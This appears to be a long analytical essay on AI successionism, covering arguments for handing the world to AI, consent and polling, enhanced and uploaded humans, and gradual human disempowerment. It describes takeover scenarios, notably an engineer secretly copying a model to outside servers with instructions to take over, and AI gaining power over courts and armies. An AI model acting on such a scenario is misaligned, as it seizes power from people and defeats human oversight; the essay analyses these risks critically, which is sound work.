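1. Designers could give artificial beings better lives than humans have, for instance by leaving out chronic pain, depression and ageing.
2. Humans and artificial beings would compete for the same limited resources.
3. We ought to give future generations the best lives we can, if the cost to ourselves is modest.
4. The future generations need not be human.
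5. So we ought to leave the planet to artificial beings.

Humanity could hand the world to AI without killing anyone if one generation decided to have no children and spent its last decades building its successors. The argument for doing this is much harder to dismiss than Moravec's cheerfulness, because it starts from most people's belief that we should leave a better world to those who come after us.

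The second step is weaker than it appears. Suppose a unit of resources produces one unit of value when it supports a human life and two when it supports an artificial one. A planet with 100 units of resources would produce 100 units of value with only humans, 200 with only artificial beings, and 199 if humans kept 1% of the resources. However good the artificial lives were, keeping that 1% for humans would never reduce the total value by more than 1%. Even on Shiller's terms, the case for extinction is only slightly stronger than the case for a small human reserve, and even a small value in variety, or in keeping a promise to people alive today, would be enough to favor the reserve.

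A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and Succession* argues for variety by imagining a marvellous artificial forest that could happily replace many poorer forests, but not all the forests on Earth. In the same comment, they defend a successionism that does not try to maximise any single quantity, and give as an example replacing every human with a copy of the AI model Claude 3 Opus. They do not seem to notice that their reasoning about forests also counts against replacing every human.

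Shiller's first step also requires the beings to be conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be them. If they weren't, they would have no experiences that could be better than ours. Researchers have no accepted test for consciousness in a machine. Asking a language model whether it is conscious is little help, since it learned to talk about feelings from text written by people who have them.

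Doubts about whether AIs are conscious do not rule out a handover for someone who goes by expected value, though they are often treated as decisive. Suppose an all-human planet has a value of 100, and there is a 20% chance that the artificial beings are conscious, in which case their lives are ten times as good as ours. Replacing everyone then has an expected value of 200 (20% of 1,000), but also an 80% chance of leaving a world with no value. Keeping 1% of the planet for humans removes that risk and lowers the expected value only to 199. Waiting would be better still if there is any prospect of learning more about consciousness, because a handover can still go ahead later but may be impossible to undo. Faggella makes consciousness a condition, so he has a reason to be as cautious here as his opponents.

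These calculations assume that the successors would leave the human share alone. If they wouldn't, setting aside a share would not protect humans. People who hope to become posthuman themselves disagree about whether the successors would leave it alone.

### Whether succession is inevitable

Sutton relies less on the quality of the successors. In the interview with Patel he gave four reasons for thinking that succession will happen whatever people want:

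- No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and there is no consensus about how the world should be run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first reason is close to Vinge's argument about competition and has the same weakness, since rivals sometimes agree on a limit. The last reason is the most doubtful, because the cleverest people seldom rule and often work for those who do. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees supports Sutton better, but chimpanzees didn't design us or choose our training. An AI system would gain power only if it acted on its own goals or people kept giving it more to decide.

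Even a correct prediction that AI will succeed humanity would not show that succession is good. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) separates three easily confused claims: that machines could replace us, that they will, and that they should. Shapiro, a commentator who once held the successionist view, accepts the first. He also thinks machines will surpass people at practically everything that matters, since no law of physics makes the human body the peak of intelligence. But he denies that they will therefore replace us, arguing that people want to survive, so there is no money in a replacement for humanity, and "No AI God will get investors".

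That reply overlooks the possibility that investors who pay for AI to write software or run factories could end up creating a successor to humanity without ever wanting one. Shapiro raises this possibility himself, imagining people who delegate a little more each year, but says only that he isn't convinced.

He is more convincing when he asks who has the authority to judge humanity inferior. But he is wrong that Faggella's position requires humanity to be unworthy and irredeemable. A successionist can admire humanity and still think that something else would be better.

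It is hard to claim that succession by AI is both inevitable and a duty, because an event can be inevitable, as death is, without anyone having a duty to hasten it. If AI will take over whatever we do, campaigning for it can change only the timing or the kind of AI that takes over. Sutton mostly asks people to change their attitude and see the machines as offspring to be proud of. Faggella's version holds up better because it is about which successor we get. It also gives him common ground with people who want to slow AI down, since a race between companies is a poor way to choose a successor.

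### The consent of the living

Parents choose whether to have children, but they don't make that choice for their neighbours. Handing the world to AI would affect about 8.3 billion people, most of whom have never heard of the idea. This is the simplest objection to a handover, and I think the strongest replies from successionists narrow the objection without refuting it.

One reply to the objection that a handover to AI would need everyone's consent is that nuclear weapons, the internet and the contraceptive pill were introduced without it. Big changes never have unanimous support, so requiring it would forbid nearly everything. But people who disliked those changes kept their votes, their property and their chance to argue for something else, while people who object to a handover might lose all three.

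Another reply is that people alive today don't own the future. Shiller's childless generation would harm none of its own members if they all agreed, and people who never exist can't complain. But billions of people want children, and stopping them would take coercion on a scale no government has attempted.

A majority vote would help justify permanently handing the world to AI, but it would not fully justify it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale gives up the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A permanent handover has the same defect, and it would also bind people who were too young to vote or not yet born.

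Torres points out that advocates have given little thought to how rule would pass from humans to AI. If most people objected and the advocates pressed on, they would need a way to overcome the resistance. The handover would then closely resemble the coups in Forethought's scenarios, with the AI as the beneficiary.

### How many people hold the view

A poll could settle whether most people would object, but there seems to be no published survey on whether people would want AI to succeed humanity. Torres asserts, without citing a survey, that of the approximately 8.3 billion people on Earth, approximately 8.3 billion do not want superintelligence, or any other digital posthumanity, to take over. Taken literally, the rounding leaves room for about 50 million people who disagree, or 0.6% of the total.

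Several polls cover related questions. Beliefnet reports on a survey of young US voters about letting AI govern. YouGov (2026) and the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked American adults about the pace and dangers of AI. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* summarises a large survey that collected forecasts from researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

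| Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Young US voters (Beliefnet) | Giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions | 41% in favour, 49% strongly opposed |
| Young US voters (Beliefnet) | Giving AI control of the world's largest militaries, with the stated aim of fewer deaths in war | 35% in favour |
| US adults (YouGov) | How fast AI is advancing | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
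| US adults (YouGov) | Whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds artificial superintelligence | 22% agree, 50% disagree |
| US adults (Future of Life Institute) | Whether advanced AI will significantly harm humanity if developed without proper safeguards | Half say very likely |
| AI researchers (IFLScience) | The chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 41.2% to 51.4% put it above 10%, depending on the wording |

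The survey of young voters poses the most difficulty for Torres's claim that practically everyone rejects AI rule. Support for AI rule was about 70 times the share that Torres's rounding allows, and it reached 55% among conservatives. But the question about armies includes a benefit in its wording, and people who are fed up with politicians may say yes to almost any alternative. People can also agree to let a machine set policy without agreeing to be replaced by it, so the survey is weak evidence of how many would welcome human extinction.

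In YouGov's polling, by contrast, hardly anyone wants AI to advance faster, and 83% agreed with a statement from Pope Leo XIV that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. People who believe that are unlikely to see today's AI as a worthy successor to humanity, though they might think differently about a future system.

The survey of 2,778 researchers measured their expectations, not their hopes. Only 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, while 41% to 51% gave more than a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. Some researchers may think humans could lose control without the result being extremely bad, which would make them at least open to succession. Or they may have answered two similar questions inconsistently, which would be enough to explain the gap, since wording alone moved the extinction figures by ten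 points.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, provide indirect evidence from guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They used language models to break down the guests' arguments, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI will do and about cause and effect, and much less about values. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. If successionism were common among prominent people in AI, they would probably disagree more openly about whether extinction is bad. But speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, and a guest who didn't mind extinction might prefer not to say so.

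Hendrycks and colleagues call the wish to accelerate AI without restriction "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and technology executives. They name several of them but don't estimate how many hold this view. Faggella has every reason to make the view sound popular, but he has claimed less support for it. When the former congressman Brad Carson told Faggella's invitation-only symposium in New York that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, Faggella said it was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

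The number of people who support successionism could grow. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay from October 2025, argues that thinking about the dangers of AI is painful, and that people will be drawn to ideas that make the loss of humanity seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. That would explain why successionism might spread among people who build AI, who feel the conflict between their work and its dangers most. It would not show that successionism is false, since a comforting belief can also be true.

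### Whether a deliberate handover is misuse

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss successionists under malicious use, among the people who might release dangerous AI agents. Most successionists are not malicious; Faggella and Shiller, for example, want the future to contain more good. Anyone who acted on such a theory would more closely match Torres's "misguided ethicists", who would destroy the world on moral grounds. But people can misuse AI with good intentions, and a handover could meet either part of the definition of misuse, by doing serious harm or by taking power illegitimately.

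The two sides dispute whether handing the world to AI would do serious harm, so applying the harm part of the definition of misuse requires first deciding who is right about successionism. Legitimacy is easier to judge. Suppose an engineer believes that a new model deserves its freedom and secretly copies it onto outside servers with instructions to take over. The engineer has seized power from everyone else alive on the model's behalf, even though they kept none of it. A coup is illegitimate even if the general governs well, and this would likewise be misuse even if the model turned out to be wise and kind.

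Giving a talk in favour of succession is not misuse of AI. A handover that people chose openly, after real debate and through institutions entitled to make the choice, would not be misuse either, though it could still be a terrible mistake. *AI 2040*, a plan in which people willingly give power to trustworthy AI, is at least an attempt at this kind of handover.

If a secret handover is misuse, AI companies have to protect their models from their own senior staff, who already have the access that a terrorist would need to steal. The number of successionists in the general population then matters less than the number in a few key jobs. If 1% of qualified people held the view and a company had 20 people who could each release its best model alone, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of them was a successionist. Most successionists would never act on their view. Requiring two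 people to approve any transfer of the model would greatly reduce the danger, without anyone having to question employees about their philosophy.

Technical work on alignment would not be enough, because an obedient AI system would also help a developer who wanted to hand it control of the world. Developers would also have to train the system to refuse power that nobody had the right to give. This requirement is odd if, as successionists believe, the system is humanity's rightful heir, but a system that accepted illegitimate power would be a poor candidate for what Faggella calls a "worthy successor".

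If the handover is a public choice, the main safeguard is being able to reverse it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and counts losing the ability to change goals as one way to lose control. By this definition, a humanity that voted to hand over power would be in control on the day of the vote, but would stay in control only if it could change its mind. People could, for example, let AI govern for ten years and then vote on whether to continue. If they could still end the arrangement, the era would not yet be post-human. But by the tenth year, AI would have been running the courts, the army and the counting of votes, and people would need all three to take power back.

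## Enhanced and uploaded humans as the successors

Many people who expect posthumans to run the world would rather become posthuman themselves than let machines built from scratch run it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2017 that humans could fade away after creating digital intelligence or could work out "what a successful merge looks like" (Torres, 2026, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*). Altman has signed up with Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading when he dies. The investor Peter Thiel wants an immortal, transformed body but doesn't want to be uploaded, saying he does not want "just a computer program that simulates me" (Torres, 2025, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*).

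Enhanced and uploaded humans would start out with human memories, families and legal rights. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since at least 2002 about whether such successors could live peacefully with everyone else.

### The 2002 treaty proposal

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the American health-law scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi proposed a "Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species". They wanted every country to outlaw starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm whose genes had been deliberately altered in a way that descendants would inherit. Countries that joined the treaty would not be able to opt out of any part of it.

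Part of their case was about safety and consent. Experiments on future children would be dangerous, and no scientist or company had the moral authority to redesign humans. They thought that only a body representing everyone on the planet could make that decision. But their most unusual argument was about war between species:

1. Once people can clone humans, some will alter the cloned cells to make "better" children.
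2. If they succeed, a new species or subspecies will emerge.
3. These posthumans will probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter".
4. Ordinary humans may see this coming and kill the posthumans first.
5. The experiments are therefore potential weapons of mass destruction, and the world should ban them.

The second step assumes that only some people would get the improvements. Annas and colleagues took this idea from the biologist Lee Silver, who imagined humanity dividing into the "GenRich" and the "naturals". They dismissed equal access as "pie in the sky", because fewer than a tenth of the world's people had modern medical care.

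No country adopted the treaty. France and Germany proposed a narrower one at the United Nations that would ban only human cloning, but in November 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend work on it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The proposed treaty would have outlawed this, but a Chinese court jailed him for three years even without it. He did not use cloning, so cloning, the first step in the argument, is not necessary for the genetic engineering of humans.

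### Bostrom's reply

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) quoted the passage about slavery and slaughter and rejected most of it. Bostrom wrote that there is always a risk that one group will decide another is fit for slavery, and that societies have built laws and institutions to prevent this. These institutions already protect people of very different strength and intelligence, so adding some enhanced people need not break them. He also doubted that there would be two species, because people would choose different enhancements and the results would overlap with the ordinary range of ability.

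He pointed out that the tallest 90% of people could in principle get together and kill or enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. A group that could win a fight does not necessarily start one. The example works partly because tall and short people belong to the same families, need each other's work, and have no reason to organise by height. A group that lived apart and could do without everyone else's labour would have fewer reasons for restraint.

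Laws also protect people less reliably than Bostrom suggests. For centuries the law in much of the Americas upheld slavery, although the enslaved people were as able as their owners. This supports Annas and colleagues' view of what powerful groups may do, but it weakens their case for a ban on genetic changes, because people enslaved members of their own species.

The fear of a pre-emptive strike seems implausible when the posthumans are genetically altered children. They would be born into ordinary families and take about two decades to grow up, so the attackers would be killing their own children and grandchildren. A strike is more plausible against uploads. A person can't be partly uploaded, so Bostrom's continuum would have a gap in it, and a single upload could become a million copies before others had decided what to think. People who feared that might well try to destroy the computers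 early.

Bostrom treated separately the case of a person so radically enhanced that they, or a small group like them, could take over the planet. He considered this prospect remote and thought that whoever created such a being would have to make sure it had humane inclinations. But beings that powerful are the ones that would start a post-human era. His reply is convincing about healthier or somewhat cleverer children, but it leaves the larger danger mostly unaddressed. The treaty does not address it either, because it covers embryos and reproductive cells and would not stop an adult from getting a brain implant or being uploaded.

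### Enhancement in 2026

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain and turn them into text or movement. So far they have mainly succeeded in restoring lost abilities. In 2023 two Californian teams reported devices that let women who had lost intelligible speech produce 62 and 78 words a minute. Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024, and he used it to move a computer cursor. These are impressive medical results, but a healthy person can talk to a computer at about 150 words a minute without surgery. Even with a faster connection to an AI system, the AI would do most of the thinking, so the person might gain less than the word "merge" suggests.

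Genetic enhancement is slower. Clinics can already choose among embryos without altering them, which the 2002 treaty would allow. A 2019 study by Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that picking the embryo with the highest genetic score out of ten would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. More accurate scores would increase the gain, but even ten points would leave a child's IQ well within the range of people alive today. The children would also need twenty years to grow up, and AI is changing much faster.

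### Uploading: scan, model, run

Uploading has a more plausible path to beings far beyond the human range, because people can copy software and run it faster. The most thorough recent review is by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The work has three parts:

- **Scan.** Researchers record activity in a living brain. After death they preserve the brain, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.
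- **Model.** The diagram shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly they affect each other or how they respond to chemical signals. Researchers have to estimate these properties from the recordings.
- **Run.** A computer calculates the activity of all the neurons from moment to moment and exchanges signals with a real or simulated body.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes of behaviour inside the brain, from a simulation, which may reproduce only the behaviour. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

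The table shows the state of the work in five animals. Most of the details come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The fly's neuron count comes from *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), which announced the complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord.

| Animal | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete maps; models reproduce basic behaviours |
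| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brains scanned, tracing under way; recordings cover about 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete maps of both sexes; models predict some circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of the brain mapped, with ongoing corrections |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre scanned; people have fully checked 104 neurons in it |

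A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly. Januszewski and Jain's group and its partners went from mapping 25,000 neurons in 2020 to 166,000 in 2026, doubling the number about every 2.2 years. At that pace, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take another 19 doublings, or roughly 42 years. This estimate relies on only two data points, so it gives just a rough idea of how much work remains.

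Money is also an obstacle. Recent zebrafish brain-mapping projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, down from about $16,500 for the first worm map. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

Computers are less of a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. If human neurons needed the same, a model of one human brain would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the best AI chips of 2025. Large AI data centres already contain many more. Researchers lack the data to put in the model, and recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain may not be possible for a long time.

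### The virtual fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a model of the fly's brain controlling a virtual body. A commentary, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, asked how the model could steer the body when it seemed to have nothing corresponding to a spinal cord. The company's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as "still very much a work-in-progress" and as built on other groups' models.

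Two weeks after the announcement, the biologist Bing Brunton responded with a deliberately absurd animal, according to the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a roundworm's wiring to a fly's simulated body. They fed signals from the fly's 148 body sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they trained a separate artificial network to turn the worm's output into movements of the fly's six legs, rewarding it for imitating real flies.

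The creature walked very realistically, though a worm has no legs and its whole nervous system has fewer neurons than a fly uses to control its legs. All the learning happened in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly wired network could have worked just as well as the worm's brain. Lifelike behaviour is therefore poor evidence that anyone has emulated a brain.

Scanning destroys the brain, so a company that sold a convincing imitation as an upload would be killing its customers, and the imitation might sincerely say that the upload had worked. Torres thinks that even a perfect upload would be somebody else, because a self can't be copied. If it could, and you had two copies and one died, you would be both alive and dead. That is a good reason to hesitate before buying an upload, but uploads could still help to run the world even if they were not the people they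 were copied from.

### What AI is expected to speed up

AI already does most of the tracing in brain maps. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods cut key errors at least tenfold, which lowers the cost of human checking to about that of taking the images. Other AI methods compress the images by up to 128 times. People still spent years checking the fly brain map by hand, so better AI could save much of the remaining work.

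AI could also help with modelling. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain described an early dataset with both the activity and the wiring of a single zebrafish larva. AI could search such data for rules that predict what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry, and researchers could then apply those rules to brains they can't record. If such rules exist and AI cut the doubling time from 2.2 years to six months, the 42 years would shrink to under ten. Amodei's "century of medical progress in a few years" would require changes of this size.

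An AI system able to deliver human uploads within a decade would probably be far more capable than the people hoping to be uploaded. Humans would become the successors only if they kept control of that AI long enough to upload themselves, and then caught up with it. If they lost control first, the AI would decide whether anybody got uploaded. Altman's hope of merging with AI therefore depends on humans first keeping control of a more capable AI, which is the problem merging is supposed to solve.

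### What cheap copying would do to wages and numbers

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson assumed that uploads, which he calls ems, would arrive before anyone could write an AI as capable as a person, and he worked out the consequences with ordinary economics. It takes decades to raise and train a good engineer, but one who was software could be copied as quickly as any other file. Employers would make copies as long as each one earned more than it cost to run.

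Suppose a million programmers earn $50 an hour, and an upload of an excellent programmer costs $2 an hour to run. The first copy earns its owner a profit of $48 an hour, so the owner makes more copies. Suppose also that pay is inversely proportional to the number of programmers, so that two million would earn $25 an hour each. Copying stays profitable until there are 25 million programmers and pay has fallen to $2 an hour. Almost all of them are uploads, because the humans can't live on that pay. If the number of copies doubled every month, starting from one, this would take just over two years.

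The final size of the workforce depends heavily on how much more software people would buy as it got cheaper. If halving the pay took four times as many workers, the workforce would reach 625 million. The wage would still end up at $2, because the cost of running a copy sets it.

Hanson expected this to happen in nearly every occupation. In his account, most ems are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, many think about a thousand times faster than humans, and the economy doubles every month or so. Humans lose their jobs but grow rich as a group, because they own most of the capital at the start. But those without savings, shares or somebody to support them could starve.

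A law guaranteeing every upload at least $20 an hour would stop the copying at 2.5 million programmers in the first version of the example. But a country without such a law could sell the same work for much less, as in Vinge's argument about competition.

The example also leaves out ordinary AI, which already writes a large share of the world's new software. With chips at $3 an hour, running a human brain on 4,500 of them would cost $13,500 an hour, so an upload would be far too expensive to use as a programmer today. Even if the cost fell to $2, an AI system that did the same job for 10 cents would put the uploads out of work too. Hanson's ems are plausible successors only if AI stays behind them, or if somebody restricts AI but allows uploads.

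### How misuse enters

Keeping enhancement for a few people is the form of misuse closest to the fears of 2002. Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds live on, and answers that the "tech oligarchs" would never let everyone else join them. That is too confident, because companies usually earn more by selling to millions of customers than to a few. A high price alone is also not misuse. But a group that wanted power would not need to exclude others forever. If its members thought a thousand times faster than everyone else, a one-month lead would give them more than eighty years of thinking time.

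Coercion could come from a state or an employer. Bostrom cites the forced eugenics programmes of the last century as a reason to leave enhancement to individuals and parents, and the same history is a reason to worry that governments might require it. An army could order its pilots to have implants. A firm could achieve almost the same result without forcing anyone, by hiring only people who already had them.

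Uploads would face dangers that no human has faced, because someone else could hold a copy of them. Whoever stole the file could run it as often as they liked, on machines the victim would never find. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a harmless precedent, in which software engineers immediately set a model of the published fly brain to play the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*. Now that the map has been published, nobody can withdraw it.

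Altering a stolen upload would be worse than copying it. The thief could change something, see whether the upload became more obedient, and restore the original if it did not. After a thousand attempts, the thief might have a skilled and loyal worker who remembered agreeing to everything.

The philosopher Hans Jonas feared that people who designed their descendants would hold power over them. Bostrom replied that the descendants would have advanced technology of their own and could undo any change they disliked. That is a fair answer about genes for health or intelligence, but it fails for changes to what a person wants, because an upload edited to enjoy obedience would not want to undo the edit.

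A dictator could fill an army and a civil service with copies of one uploaded officer whose mind had been edited. This would resemble Reeves's coup with uploads in place of robots, and it would likewise become post-human only if the copies stopped obeying or the ruler also became an upload. Editing makes disobedience less likely, but a mind that has been edited a thousand times may behave unexpectedly in new situations.

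### Whether humans could live beside posthumans

Torres distinguishes two views of what should happen to everyone else if enhanced or uploaded people came to run the world. On the coexistence view, posthumans and ordinary humans should live side by side. On the replacement view, posthumans should take humanity's place and our species should disappear. Either outcome would be a post-human era.

Torres argues that posthumans would coexist with ordinary humans only briefly before replacing them, because posthumans would have no use for ordinary humans and would want their resources. Some posthumans might even think it kinder to let the human species end. Torres quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways".

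According to this argument, posthumans could drive humans to extinction without hating them, just as people have driven many animals to extinction by turning their habitats into farmland. But humans would not necessarily die out because they were useless, and there are three serious reasons to think they could last longer than Torres expects.

The law might protect unenhanced humans. Uploads would begin as citizens, under courts and constitutions that already protect people who can't work. Posthumans would also need rules among themselves, since they would differ in power and any of them might one day be the weaker party. A rule that allowed the strong to take from the weak would threaten most of them. But they could write a rule that protected only posthumans, much as slaveholding republics protected citizens and excluded slaves.

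Property gives humans something more definite to defend. Hanson compares humans to today's pensioners, whom younger people could easily rob but don't, partly because they rely on the same laws to protect their own savings. But young people also expect to grow old, and their parents are among the pensioners, while an upload will never become a biological human again. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them when settlers wanted the land, even though the settlers relied on property law among themselves.

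The third reason is that posthumans would give up very little by sparing humans. Torres says the posthumans' ambitions include swarms of solar collectors around the Sun. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone.

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky gave the best-known objection to the idea that a superintelligent AI would spare humanity because doing so would take few resources. He compared the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $77. You can't get $77 from Arnault just by pointing out how little he would miss it. Similarly, the AI would spare humanity only if it cared enough to give up the sunlight.

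Descent from humans matters here because an upload might have a biological sister, or remember a childhood by the sea, and would need little persuading to give up a billionth of the Sun's light for biological humans. Even if only one posthuman in a thousand felt this way, that minority could buy everyone's share, provided the others respected the purchase. An AI system built from scratch might have no such attachment. But repeated editing and copying could remove it from uploads too, especially if owners kept the versions that worked hardest and never asked to contact their families.

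Preserving humans would also take the largest share of posthumans' resources at the beginning. Before posthumans could build anything in space, they would compete with humans for power stations, land and cooling water on Earth. Humans would still own most of these and might still control the armies, so they could bargain for lasting guarantees. Humans would be foolish to wait until preserving them took only a billionth of posthumans' resources, because by then they would have nothing to bargain with.

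Coexistence could also end without conflict. If 30% of each generation uploaded and had no biological children, while the rest had just enough to replace themselves, the biological population would fall below 3% of its original size after ten generations. The decline would probably slow, since families who refused to upload would tend to raise children who refused too.

Torres is therefore right that coexistence would be fragile, but has not shown that it must fail. Coexistence would be safest if there were many posthumans who had chosen their own changes and still had human relatives. If a single owner controlled a million edited copies of uploaded people, humans would depend on that owner's goodwill.

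## Losing control gradually, with no misuse

In all the cases so far, somebody sets out to attack humanity, seize power, hand the world to AI or change what humans are. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their future without anyone intending it. Firms, governments and individuals would keep choosing AI over people for particular jobs because it was cheaper or better. Each choice might be sensible, but after enough of them people would no longer be able to change course.

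### Why institutions have served people

Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees it. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. A government that starved its people would run out of taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

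In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Firms pay people, who spend the money on what firms make. A coffee drinker can rely on farmers, shippers and baristas she has never met because she has money, which she gets mainly by working. If AI did her work instead, she would have less money, and firms would have less reason to supply her with coffee.

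Earlier machines also replaced workers, but they took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. AI could eventually do both. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would then be slower than rivals that did not. It would also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for its human staff, while few such requirements would apply to its AI. Students would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon do, which would leave fewer skilled people to hire.

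People might not notice the danger in time, because wages could rise at first. If AI does nine tenths of the work on a bridge very cheaply, the builders who do the last tenth can charge more, since nobody can finish a bridge without them. Their pay falls when AI learns to do that part too. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow for years and then collapse shortly before full automation. Voters would lose bargaining power while their pay was still rising.

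Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Beliefs and customs need people to hold them and pass them on, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on to each other could keep spreading even if it harmed humans. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. But humans did most of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining, so the case only slightly resembles a culture that could continue without them.

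The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their citizens largely because they needed them. Kulveit and colleagues add that even autocracies have had to educate their workers, and that this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later. A "rentier state", by contrast, relies on income such as oil revenue and can focus more on the army and the elite than on everyone else.

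### A state that lives on AI firms

AI could turn an ordinary country into something like a rentier state. Suppose, for example, that a country of 50 million people produces $1 trillion a year. Workers earn 60% of this and firms keep the rest as profit. The government taxes wages and profits at 30% and has no other taxes. AI then takes over most of the work. Output triples, but the workers' share falls to 10%, and AI firms earn the other 90%.

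| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 billion | $300 billion |
| Profits | $400 billion | $2,700 billion |
| Tax on wages | $180 billion | $90 billion |
| Tax on profits | $120 billion | $810 billion |
| Wage tax as a share of revenue | 60% | 10% |

Before the change, a month-long general strike would cost the government nearly all of that month's $25 billion in revenue, because firms could make no profit without workers. Afterwards, the same strike would cost it $7.5 billion out of $75 billion.

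Suppose also that schools and hospitals cost $100 billion a year, and that without them workers would eventually produce 40% less. In the old economy, closing them would reduce revenue by $120 billion, so even a ruler who cared only about money would keep them open. In the new one, closing them would reduce wages by $120 billion but revenue by $36 billion, so the same ruler would gain $64 billion a year by closing them.

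A government that cared about its people could afford the schools and hospitals much more easily, since they would take up a ninth of its revenue instead of a third. Funding would therefore depend on whether officials cared, or had to care because of elections. Elections might be enough. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, partly because they vote, even though they pay little tax on wages.

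But voters would have to compete with AI firms for the government's attention. If one AI firm earned a third of the profits, it would pay $270 billion in tax, three times as much as all the country's workers together. Its threat to move abroad would worry the finance ministry far more than a workers' strike. The firm might also use that threat to lower its taxes, and the government would then collect less than the table shows.

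The evidence from oil states is mixed. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries and found that oil wealth made them less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied a much longer period and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969, and it still is, so good institutions may resist the temptation that oil wealth creates. Oil states are also an imperfect guide because they still need human soldiers, police and clerks. A government that had also automated those jobs would depend on its people less than any oil state has.

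### How one loss leads to another

The obvious remedy is to share the money. Suppose the government pays out half of its $900 billion equally, which comes to $9,000 a person. Average after-tax income from wages has fallen from $8,400 to $4,200, but the payment brings average income to $13,200. People are more than 50% better off than before, and the government still has $450 billion for everything else, which is more than its previous budget.

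However, people now get about two thirds of their income from the government, while the government gets only a tenth of its income from their work. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Redistribution repairs the economy by relying on the state to stay responsive to its people, just as the state is losing one of its main reasons to do so. A ministry that could stop the payments would also have power over anyone considering protest.

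Other remedies have the same weakness. People could ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI-made media, but that would give officials more control over what citizens read and believe. They could give voters more power over the state, but voters who got their news and advice from AI would be easier to sway. Firms could use their profits from automation to influence both the state and voters, as tobacco companies did for decades by lobbying governments and shaping public attitudes to smoking.

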